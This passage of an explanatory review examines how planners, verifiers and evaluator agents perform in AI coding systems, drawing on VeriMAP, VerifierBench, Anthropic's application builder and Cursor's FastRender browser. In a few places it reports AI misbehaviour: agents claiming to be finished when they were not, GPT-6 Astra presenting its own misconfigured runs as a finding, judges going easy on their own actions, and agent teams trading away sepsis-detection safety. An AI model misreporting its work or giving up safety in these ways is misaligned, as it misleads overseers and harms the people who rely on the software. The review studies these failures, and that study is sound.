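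The generic verifier's reported false-accept rate on HumanEval doesn't fit the final scores. It falsely accepted answers on 13.51% of tasks, but only 11.04% of its system's final answers were wrong. A variant limited to one round of planning got 13.50% wrong, so the error table probably counts first-round verdicts, at least for the coding benchmarks, though the paper doesn't specify this.

That leaves some doubt about VeriMAP's own error rates. On BigCodeBench-Hard, its checks passed 17 wrong solutions and failed 16 right ones. Based on the single-round variant's totals of 23 right and 51 wrong, those are 33% of wrong solutions and 70% of right ones. Based on the final totals of 30 right and 44 wrong, the rates would be 39% and 53%.

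Either way, the checks barely separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Between 29% and 45% of the solutions they accepted were correct, compared with 31% to 41% of all solutions. The checks worked better on HumanEval, where they accepted roughly a quarter to a third of the incorrect solutions and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

The large number of checks helps explain the false rejects. VeriMAP ran an average of about 14 Python checks and two plain-language checks per BigCodeBench-Hard task, and a single failed check could fail a subtask. If each of 16 checks independently rejected 3% of correct solutions, 39% of correct solutions would fail at least one. Xu and colleagues mention weighting the checks by importance as a possible improvement.

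Writing checks in Python doesn't make them reliable either. On Olympiads, VeriMAP ran about 11 Python checks per problem and still accepted most wrong answers. The checks are useful where confirming an answer is easier than finding it. In one problem, the task was to find a value of x that can never solve a given equation, whatever the value of the parameter a. The executor answered 2 and −2, and the generic verifier accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that substituted each value into the equation. This showed that −2 is always a solution, and the executor then gave the right answer, 2.

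The full VeriMAP solved seven more BigCodeBench-Hard tasks than the single-round variant, although its checks barely distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and so can't raise accuracy by selecting the good ones. It probably gained because rejections led to more attempts, each starting from a specific error message, though some of the gain may be luck. VeriMAP averaged 1.85 rounds of planning per task, compared with 1.07 for the system with the generic verifier, which gained nothing from replanning.

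### Plan or checks

The variants only partly separate the effect of the plan from that of the checks. A plan alone did little for code, where gpt-4o-mini solved 20 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks by itself and 21 when gpt-4.1 planned for it. On GSM8K, planning without verification cut gpt-4o-mini's score from 90.0% to 57.2%. But the system without a verifier also lacked VeriMAP's named inputs and outputs, so each executor had to find what it needed in the raw text of earlier results.

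The single-round variant of VeriMAP keeps the plan, the named values and the checks, but doesn't act on failed checks. It scored 89.2% on GSM8K, so rejecting bad work can't explain most of the recovery from 57.2%. The named values probably account for part of it, and Xu and colleagues suggest that writing checks also leads the planner to write better plans. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the single-round variant solved only two more tasks than planning without verification, and retries and replanning added another seven.

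None of the variants had checks without a plan. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested that combination in a small pilot study. Its agent answers questions that require four linked facts. Ordinary programs check whether each result is present, has the right type and appears in a source, and the agent must either satisfy these checks or decline to answer. The agent correctly answered eight of ten questions with checks and no planner, one with both, and none without checks, whether or not it had a planner.

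The plans left too few steps for each subtask and let early mistakes spread. The agent had 12 steps per question, so a plan with four subtasks left three steps for each, just enough to search, read and answer once. In one question about a navigator who explored the coast of a particular continent, the second subtask returned the wrong person, and the third built on that answer and produced James Cook. Each answer passed its own checks, but no check covered how the answers fitted together. Hao and colleagues had found the same weakness in models that judge plans.

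Afoud and Wu suggest that planning and verification are partial substitutes, because both constrain an agent that would otherwise wander. They write that planning's advantage disappeared once verification was added. But they saw that advantage only in informal runs with larger models. The comparison with verification used a small model with 8 billion parameters, which had gained nothing from planning even without verification. The test also had only five distinct questions, each asked twice. And the versions with checks had other safeguards, such as a block on repeating the same action, which may explain much of their success.

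The pilot had no coding tasks. In software, a full test suite can check how separate parts fit together, as it did for the online shop's page counts.

Evidence from actual coding tasks is more favorable to planning. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) gave one executor the same SWE-bench Verified issues with different plans and kept the surrounding software fixed. Better plans substantially raised the share of issues it solved. The executor always had up to 100 turns for the repair, so planning didn't reduce its budget as it did in VReAct. Some of the plans came from stronger models, which probably worked out part of the solution while planning. In a preliminary check, two models that wrote their own plans each solved about two percentage points more issues than without one.

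The quality of a plan also depends on the information given to the planner. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, studied agents that repeatedly improve small programs for graphics chips. At each stage, they kept the programs fixed and varied the planner's information. A separate planning step made results worse when the planner had no feedback such as debugger output or speed measurements. It helped when the feedback was accurate, mainly for weaker models. Every model did worse when the researchers swapped feedback between programs.

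These results suggest that a plan helps when a stronger model writes it, when each subtask has enough steps, and when it draws on accurate test results. They don't show that a planner would add much to a strong executor that can already run a project's tests.

### Checks by current models

VeriMAP's error rates come from models that were current in 2025. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 newer models write executable checks. Each model received a task and its environment, but no reference solution, and wrote one verifier. The researchers then ran the verifier on hidden correct and incorrect solutions, including alternative correct solutions and incorrect ones meant to trick it.

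For the 47 coding tasks, taken from SWE-bench Verified, the hidden solutions were 190 valid patches (sets of code changes) and 444 invalid ones.

| Model writing the verifier | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6-astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 19 models | 40.2% | 90.6% |

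The two best models accept at most one in forty invalid patches. When they pass a patch, the odds that it is correct rise about thirtyfold, whereas a pass from VeriMAP's checks hardly changed the odds on BigCodeBench-Hard. The improvement is large, though the comparison is loose because Yin and colleagues built their wrong patches deliberately, and an executor's own mistakes may be harder to catch. The remaining weakness is that the best models reject about a fifth of valid patches, and the average model rejects well over half.

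Yin and colleagues analysed the records of nine models across all kinds of task and found that 88% to 96% of false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every solution they checked, right or wrong. An executor can't pass such a verifier by doing the task correctly, so it needs new checks, which in VeriMAP come with a new plan.

Many of these verifiers enforce a rule that isn't in the task. Fixing one bug in the web framework Django required changing a file named `__init__.py`, but GPT-6-astra's verifier rejected any patch that touched a file with that name, including all four valid patches. The model had tested its verifier before submitting it, but only on a sample solution that changed a different file. In seven other cases, the model also tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a verifier on several different valid solutions, though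 they haven't measured how much that helps.

The instructions and tools given to a model also affect how well it writes verifiers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with VerifierBench, had one model, GLM-5.2, write verifiers in eight agent programs. On SWE-bench Verified, agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best program was the study's own, which tells the model what evidence the verifier will see and gives it nine rules for writing checks. One rule is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct work from incorrect work, for instance by testing for the type of an error instead of its exact wording. On a customer-service benchmark, removing the nine rules cut agreement from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

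Agents also write tests for their own code while they work, but these seem to help less. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. When the researchers told four models to write more or fewer tests, the number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. Most models' test files printed values more often than they checked them, so the agents were partly using them to see what the code did. Unlike VeriMAP's checks, these tests couldn't stop an agent from submitting its work.

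Checks that people write have the opposite fault. Zhang and colleagues found that official benchmark verifiers more often accept wrong solutions than reject right ones. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their first 267 tasks because of defects in the official verifiers or answer keys. In 35 of those 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

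## Anthropic's application builder with a separate evaluator

VeriMAP's planner could write its checks in advance because each benchmark task was small and well defined. A request for a whole application is much vaguer, and some of what matters, such as how a page looks, can't be settled by a test. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a system he built at Anthropic to handle such requests. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and an executor writes the code. A verifier, which he calls the evaluator, then opens the application in a browser and uses it. All three are copies of Claude with different instructions.

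### From a short request to a definition of "done"

Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because he feared that a wrong detail in the specification would spread into everything built on it. His colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe an example from an earlier Anthropic system in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The system's first agent could list hundreds of features at the outset, and later sessions then had to carry out its design mistakes.

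The planner runs only once. Its specification then stays fixed, and the executor and evaluator work out the details. VeriMAP's planner, by contrast, draws up a new plan after repeated failures.

The executor works in stages called sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification. Before writing any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator objects if the proposal is too large, the tests are weak or an unusual case is missing. The two agents exchange files until they agree on what Rajasekaran calls a sprint contract, which defines what "done" means for that sprint. For example, the specification might include a level editor, while the contract requires that dragging the mouse with one tool fills a rectangle with the chosen tile.

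In Anthropic's application builder, the executor helps write the checks, whereas VeriMAP hides them from its executor. The executor and evaluator can therefore discover that they understand a feature differently when resolving the difference takes only a few messages. Because they are the same model, they can also share a misunderstanding, and no person reviews the contract.

After each sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running application using Playwright, a tool that lets programs control a browser. It also tests the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint fails if any score falls below its minimum. If the scores were averaged instead, a game that looked good but couldn't be played might pass, because scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3 average 7.5.

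### The game maker

For his main comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent and to the full system, both running Claude Opus 4.5. He asked for a program that lets users make simple retro video games. It needed a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), behaviours for those objects, and a mode for playing the game.

| System | Time | Cost |
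|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked plausible until he tried to play a game. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard, because the code connecting them to the running game was broken.

The full system's planner had turned the request into a plan that covered, over ten sprints, 16 features, including animation, music, an AI level designer and links for sharing games. Rajasekaran could move a character and play the game, but it still had faults that the evaluator had missed. His character sank into a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way through a level.

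The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. These are three of the failures that the evaluator reported during the build:

| Agreed criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with the chosen tile | Tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended |
| The user can select and delete an object's starting point | The delete key needed two stored values, but a click set only one |
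| A request to the server can reorder animation frames | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

According to Prabaker, the third fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The evaluator found it by using the running application. The reports were specific enough for the executor to act on them without further investigation.

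Rajasekaran ran each system once and judged both results himself, knowing which was which. One run of each is enough to show that the full system can produce a working game and that its evaluator can catch real faults, but not how often either system succeeds. The comparison also can't separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's, or from the effect of spending 22 times as much money.

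The same $200 would have paid for 22 runs of the single agent. If only one run in ten produced a working game, 22 runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one. But someone would still have to play the games to find one that worked, so this alternative needs a verifier too.

### Why models go easy on their own work

Rajasekaran separated the roles because agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, but it also affected work with testable results.

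Part of the cause is that the model treats the work as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same action in two settings, either after the turn in which a model produced it or when a user presented it. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, the models more often failed to report wrong or risky actions that appeared to be their own. The actions were the same in both settings, so their quality can't explain the difference. Evaluating the work in a separate session removes the cue that the model produced it.

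A separate evaluator doesn't remove every bias, because the judge may still be the same model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews research which found that models favour their own judgments, and those of related models, even after researchers account for quality. One proposed explanation is that models prefer familiar text, which includes their own. Another is that they recognise the text as theirs, though the evidence for this is only correlational.

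Stronger models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and sometimes increased it.

A model can also report its own mistake as a finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that accepted the same set-up would also have accepted the conclusion.

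Rajasekaran's evaluator was also lenient at first, although it was separate from the executor. It found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. He read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its prompt to address them. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. He still considers it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an executor critical of its own work.

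Prabaker reports that the team also tried showing the evaluator a record of the executor's reasoning. They preferred to give it a structured summary, because the full record could lead the evaluator to share the executor's mistaken confidence. The reviewers in the Bun port likewise couldn't see the first agent's reasoning.

Correcting the evaluator this way made Rajasekaran's own judgment its standard. He also used that judgment to compare the finished applications, which favours a system tuned to his preferences. This bias matters little for a game that ignores the keyboard, since anyone would call it broken, but it weakens his claim that the full system's version was more polished.

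Giving the executor written criteria can improve its work even without the evaluator's feedback. In an earlier experiment with web pages, Rajasekaran gave both agents four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Even the first drafts, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Xu and colleagues suspected a similar effect in VeriMAP, where writing checks may have led to better plans.

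The evaluator then sent each page back for 5 to 15 rounds of changes. One run, for a Dutch art museum, produced a tidy dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, the executor discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. He also found that telling the agents the best designs were "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. A rising score shows that the executor is getting better at satisfying the evaluator, but a person may not think the work is improving. Prabaker adds that scores aren't very comparable between products or between runs.

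### What changed with a stronger model

Rajasekaran argues that each part of such a system rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, so a better model can make a part unnecessary. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often rushed to finish as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold, so Anthropic's earlier system periodically replaced the session with a fresh one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush in this way, so Rajasekaran removed the session resets.

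He first cut back the rest of the game-maker system drastically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. With the next model, Opus 4.6, he took out the sprints, so the executor built the whole application in one stretch and the evaluator examined it at the end. He kept the planner because without it the executor started coding immediately and built an application with fewer features.

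He tested the new arrangement by asking for a program for composing, recording and mixing music in a browser. The run took just under four hours and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
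| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39 together, about 8% of the total. The second and third builds, which acted on those evaluations, cost $42.77. Stopping after the first build would have brought the total to $71.54, so the evaluations and the repairs they prompted raised the cost by about three quarters.

The evaluator caught features that only appeared to be complete. After the first build, it reported that users couldn't move music clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the sound effects had no visual editors, although the specification explicitly required all three features. After the second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users still couldn't split a clip or drag its edge to change its length.

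Rajasekaran then used the program's built-in agent to make a short piece with a melody, drums and reverb. The program worked, but the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls responded but couldn't judge the sound.

He concluded from these builds that the evaluator's value depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the model can reliably do alone. The applications were near that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks unaided, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on those, but it still helped with the harder parts.

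This is plausible, but his evidence is mostly his own impression of a few builds. The model, the application and the structure of the system all changed between the two main examples, so the fall from $200 to $125 doesn't measure what removing the sprints saved.

### When an evaluator is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows why the limit matters. As before, p is the chance that the executor gets a piece of work right, and e is the share of wrong results that the verifier passes. Let c be the cost of a check, and L the amount saved by catching a fault early, after paying for the repair. If false rejects are rare, the check pays for itself when

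(1-p)(1-e)L > c

Suppose a check costs $10, catches 70% of faults, and saves $200 for each fault it catches. If the executor fails half the time, the check saves an average of $70. If the executor fails 2% of the time, the check saves an average of $2.80, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even at a failure rate of about 7%.

A better model raises p on any given task, so a check that was once worthwhile may no longer be. It can become worthwhile again when people give the new model harder work. On tasks far beyond the model's ability, though, the executor can't fix the faults that the evaluator reports. Rejecting a bad result then only prevents the harm of delivering it, so L is smaller.

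The harm a mistake would do can matter as much as its likelihood, so a rare fault may justify a check if it would reach many users. This may help explain why companies differ in their use of judges. Spotify uses a model as a judge in code migrations across thousands of components, while Cursor removed the judge from a large team of agents that was building a web browser.

Current models still leave work unfinished, which was the main fault the evaluator caught in the music program. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before a long task is complete and lists what remains or offers to continue. This happens more often when the model is set to think less. The guide also advises developers to review systems they wrote for earlier models.

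The full design is less suited to existing software than to new projects such as the game maker and the music program. Wilson said it would need substantial testing and customisation for each existing project, partly because the evaluator must learn the conventions already in use. Prabaker didn't name any tool in production at Anthropic that the system had built from start to finish, but said Anthropic had reused parts of the approach, such as having one agent fix a bug and another evaluate the fix.

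A model judge also adds less when a program can check the whole result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led, 999 helped, and none was a separate evaluator. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared code. For safety, a classifier also screened every command and file edit before it ran.

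The experimenters had given these agents 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the definitions they needed. In an earlier run, which began in early August and took eleven days, the agents had to write the intermediate statements themselves. According to Anthropic, they also checked one another's statements. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is a useful step towards the theorem, so that still depended on the models' judgment.

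## Cursor's browser project, which dropped its judge

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. It dropped the system's evaluator, which it called a judge, even though no program can check a whole browser the way Lean checks a proof. Cursor also stopped requiring each change to work before it joined the shared code. Wilson Lin, an engineer, started the browser, FastRender, as a side project in late 2025 and then used it to study how large teams of agents behave. He never meant it to compete with Chrome.

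### From equal agents to a tree of planners

Lin began with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote a plan and started on it, and he repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the whole project and often announced success far too early. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the team designs that followed.

Cursor first had agents of equal rank share a file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got through only as much work as one to three would have. Cursor then tried a version without locks, in which a change to the file failed if another agent had altered it in the meantime. This was more robust, but the deeper problem, Lin reports in *Scaling long-running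 autonomous coding*, was that with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

The second design separated the roles. A planner set out the approach, a lead agent (which Cursor calls the "executor") assigned tasks to workers, and the workers wrote the code. A judge then decided whether the job was finished or needed another round. This design resolved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and agents that had started in the wrong direction couldn't correct themselves until the next round.

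Cursor therefore merged the planner into the lead agent, which could now revise its plan at any time and no longer had to wait for every worker. The agent soon began pausing at random, stopped launching workers, wrote code itself and claimed to be finished when it wasn't. Lin blames the number of duties it had, listing nine that range from research and planning to reviewing code, merging it and deciding when the job was done.

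In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. When part of the job is large enough, it creates another planner to handle that part, and that planner can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. It then reports to the planner that set the task, including any concerns or departures from the instructions. The planner can issue new tasks after every report, not only after failures.

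### Why the judge and the merging agent went

Cursor removed the judge when it adopted the continuous lead agent. Lin explains that agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to completion, and that he wanted to keep the system simple. The judge had only decided whether to run another round, so it had little use in a design without rounds. Its removal is therefore weak evidence about the value of an evaluator like Rajasekaran's, which reported specific faults. The change did have a drawback, because the lead agent took over the decision about whether to continue, and it claimed to be finished too early.

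Lin's two accounts differ on when Cursor dropped the judge. In his January post, he describes the system that built the browser as one in which planners create further planners and a judge still runs at the end of each cycle. In his later account, Cursor had already dropped the judge in the design before that one. The judge may therefore still have been in use during the browser's main run.

Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent that every merge had to go through. It was meant to control quality across the project and keep workers from colliding, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single gate has 3.6 seconds to check each one. Running the checks in parallel doesn't fully solve this, because two changes that pass separately can fail together. If one worker renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, each version compiles but the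 combination doesn't. A gate that guarantees working code has to test each change together with everything merged before it.

Central checking does catch errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements in which errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with a central coordinator. If the coordinator's checking explains the whole difference, it caught about three-quarters of the errors.

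FastRender's workers still had other checks. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin mentions the strict Rust compiler, copies of the official web standards, and screenshots that the agents compared with reference images.

### Letting small errors through

The system ran for a week without human intervention. It made 10 million tool calls, reached about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, and that the project had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all those commits came from that week, they averaged only about 180 an hour.

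Cursor at first required every commit to be fully correct, and the system stalled. A single typo or changed interface could stop everyone, because workers left their own tasks to fix it and many got in one another's way. Cursor then allowed small errors into the shared code, expecting that some agent would soon repair them. Lin says the error rate "remains small and constant", but he publishes no figure or chart for it and doesn't define an error. His examples, such as typos and changed interfaces, are mostly ones a compiler would report. He suggests keeping a separate branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

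A steady rate could arise because, if errors enter at a rate of a per hour and each lasts t hours on average, the number of open errors settles at a × t. For example, if one commit in 50 breaks something, at 1,000 commits an hour, and agents repair each break in six minutes on average, about two errors are open at any moment. If the breaks are independent, the code is free of errors only about 14% of the time, but an agent preparing a release has only about two errors to fix on average.

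This works only for errors that somebody notices. Suppose one in a hundred errors escapes every check. A new hidden error then appears every five hours, and after a week there are about 34. A repair pass that uses the same checks would miss them all.

Errors can also cause more errors, such as when a worker builds on a faulty function or two workers make conflicting repairs. If each error causes m more before someone fixes it, the number of open errors settles at a × t / (1-m). That is twice as many at m = 0.5 as at m = 0, and ten times as many at m = 0.9. Once m reaches 1, the number grows without limit.

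Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured what happens to hidden errors. They took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. In two-thirds of those cases, the code already failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on such code ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared.

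The agents in that experiment never saw the tests, and nobody asked them to repair old failures. FastRender's workers, by contrast, saw compiler errors whenever they built the code. Lin's claim could therefore be true of compiler errors even while hidden faults accumulated.

A smaller team of agents can enforce stricter checks because far fewer changes have to wait for each one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and a summary with the same title reports that he responded by strictly enforcing CI.

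### Building the browser from outside

Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the public code didn't compile. The compiler found 34 errors, the project's CI was failing, and none of the latest 100 or so commits compiled cleanly.

These failures don't show whether the error rate was steady. A hundred commits cover six minutes at the peak rate, or about half an hour at 180 an hour, so they are closer to one observation than to a hundred independent ones. But Cursor evidently published the code without the kind of repair pass that Lin later recommended.

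Lin, posting on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the system can leave the code incomplete for a while "but does converge". He had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build and CI. Another commenter asked how he had fixed it and who had written certain commits. The answer matters because a repair made by a person wouldn't show that the agents could converge by themselves.

The new version did build. Willison ran it on his Mac and reported in a note, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), that Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus icon floated near Google's search button. In the interview a few days later, Lin showed him GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow. JavaScript didn't run because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building its engine.

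Other critics objected to borrowed code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had announced a rendering engine written from scratch and a custom JavaScript engine. A forum commenter, nindalf, found that the project used a library for running JavaScript, as well as html5ever and cssparser from the existing browser engine Servo. Lin accepted that the agents could have written some of these parts and said he had begun to replace them. He denied that the agents had just glued libraries together, and said the parts they were developing included page layout, text handling and a JavaScript engine. Willison's screenshots support his denial, since an existing engine wouldn't have made such obvious mistakes, but Truell overstated the case by saying the rendering engine was written from scratch.

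The agents were able to add the libraries because Lin's instructions, as he told Willison, didn't specify which parts they had to write themselves. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed one before the other agents had finished theirs. The compiler didn't flag this because using an existing library isn't an error. In a later run, Lin listed the libraries that agents must not use, which solved the problem.

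Poorly structured code can also compile. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a system that scores 4. The company sells the tool that produced the score, but Lin also says that an early version had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found a similar problem when agents extended their own programs in stages, with the average number of highly complex functions per program rising from 3.6 to 23.7.

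Agents can sometimes repair such damage. In a later run, Lin had them split the browser into many crates. This left the project badly broken, but the agents had it working again within a few days. The compiler could identify much of what was broken, so this task was well suited to tolerating errors and repairing them later.

The critic embedding-shapes then built a browser with one agent in three days. According to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026), it had 20,000 lines of code and used no Rust libraries, while FastRender had about 1.6 million lines of Rust. The two browsers don't have the same features, but a million lines of code is weak evidence of how much a system has achieved.

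### Cursor brings checking back

By July 2026, Cursor had redesigned the system. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin wrote that "errors accumulate" when many agents work for a long time. He asked the old and new systems to build the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without access to its code or tests, and graded both on a hidden suite of millions of queries. Their scores differed most when the model Grok 4.5 filled every role.

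| Grok 4.5 run | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time compared | just under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates | 54 | 9 |

Conflicts in the old system were still accelerating when Cursor paused the run. The old system had made about 70 times as many commits as the new one, and Lin concludes that most were wasted effort. The browser project's peak of 1,000 commits an hour is therefore also a weak measure of progress.

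The old design did eventually pass the whole suite with Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, but its database engine was 64,305 lines long, compared with 9,908 for the new system. All four configurations of the new system reached 100% on the suite.

In the new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer. One sees everything the worker did, another only its output, and another only the shared code. Some run on different models, so they are less likely to miss the same problems. Lin suspects that these reviewers contributed much of the improvement and says they cost far less than the work they check. He changed everything at once, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. The reviewers avoid the integrator's main weakness because many can work at the same time.

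Cursor's commercial agents already had extra checks in February. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* describes agents that wait for a person to approve their plan and then check one another's work.

### Who is responsible for the whole

Cursor's tolerance for errors depends on agents trusting that others will soon fix them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this trust can be misplaced. In the experiment, either one agent or a team of a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the test data.

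Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but at most 5 for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a more capable model doesn't reliably solve the problem.

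Records of the sepsis runs suggest that teams scored lower because they tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss patients. Teams that did discover the problem were also less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether the agents in each run had tested the program, found the problem and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and on the news task it held consistently for only one model.

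Reviews by other coders or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat. Telling every coder to be responsible for safety also failed. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well on some models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document from the manager setting out safety requirements for the whole system. It brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

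The study measured how agents handled a conflict between safety and cost, not how many bugs they left, and Cursor built its browser with OpenAI's models. Still, the coders' behaviour resembles that of Cursor's first agents, which avoided the hard parts when no agent was responsible for them. Cursor's workers did all rush to fix the same typo, but it blocked their own tasks, whereas a missed sepsis case harmed only the finished product. Each of Cursor's planners is responsible for part of the request, but the planners write no code, and the workers don't see the whole. The agent that Lin proposed for repairing the release branch could fill the role of a safety lead if it can change any file and has written requirements for the whole browser to test against.

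## Spotify's code migrations across thousands of components

Cursor's agents all worked on one program, and the hard part was making the pieces fit together. Agents at Spotify, the music-streaming company, make the same change in thousands of separate components, such as backend services and data pipelines, each owned by a team that maintains it. A typical change, which engineers call a migration, moves every component from an old version of a software library to a new one. The agent that edits the code is called Honk and runs on Claude.

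### One change, thousands of owners

Spotify used to migrate its code by hand. A team with a new version of its library sent instructions to hundreds of other teams, and each updated its own components. Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, recalls in Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours* that each migration took months and that the company managed perhaps ten a year. Meanwhile, Spotify's code was growing seven times faster than its number of engineers.

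Spotify then built Fleetshift, a program that runs a script on every repository in a list and opens a pull request with each result. In a 2023 account of Fleetshift, Spotify reported that the time for a new version of its main backend framework to reach 70% of services had fallen from about 200 days to less than seven. The remaining services were harder to update because programmers can call the same function in many ways, and a script needs a rule for each. One script for updating Java libraries grew to more than 20,000 lines, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*.

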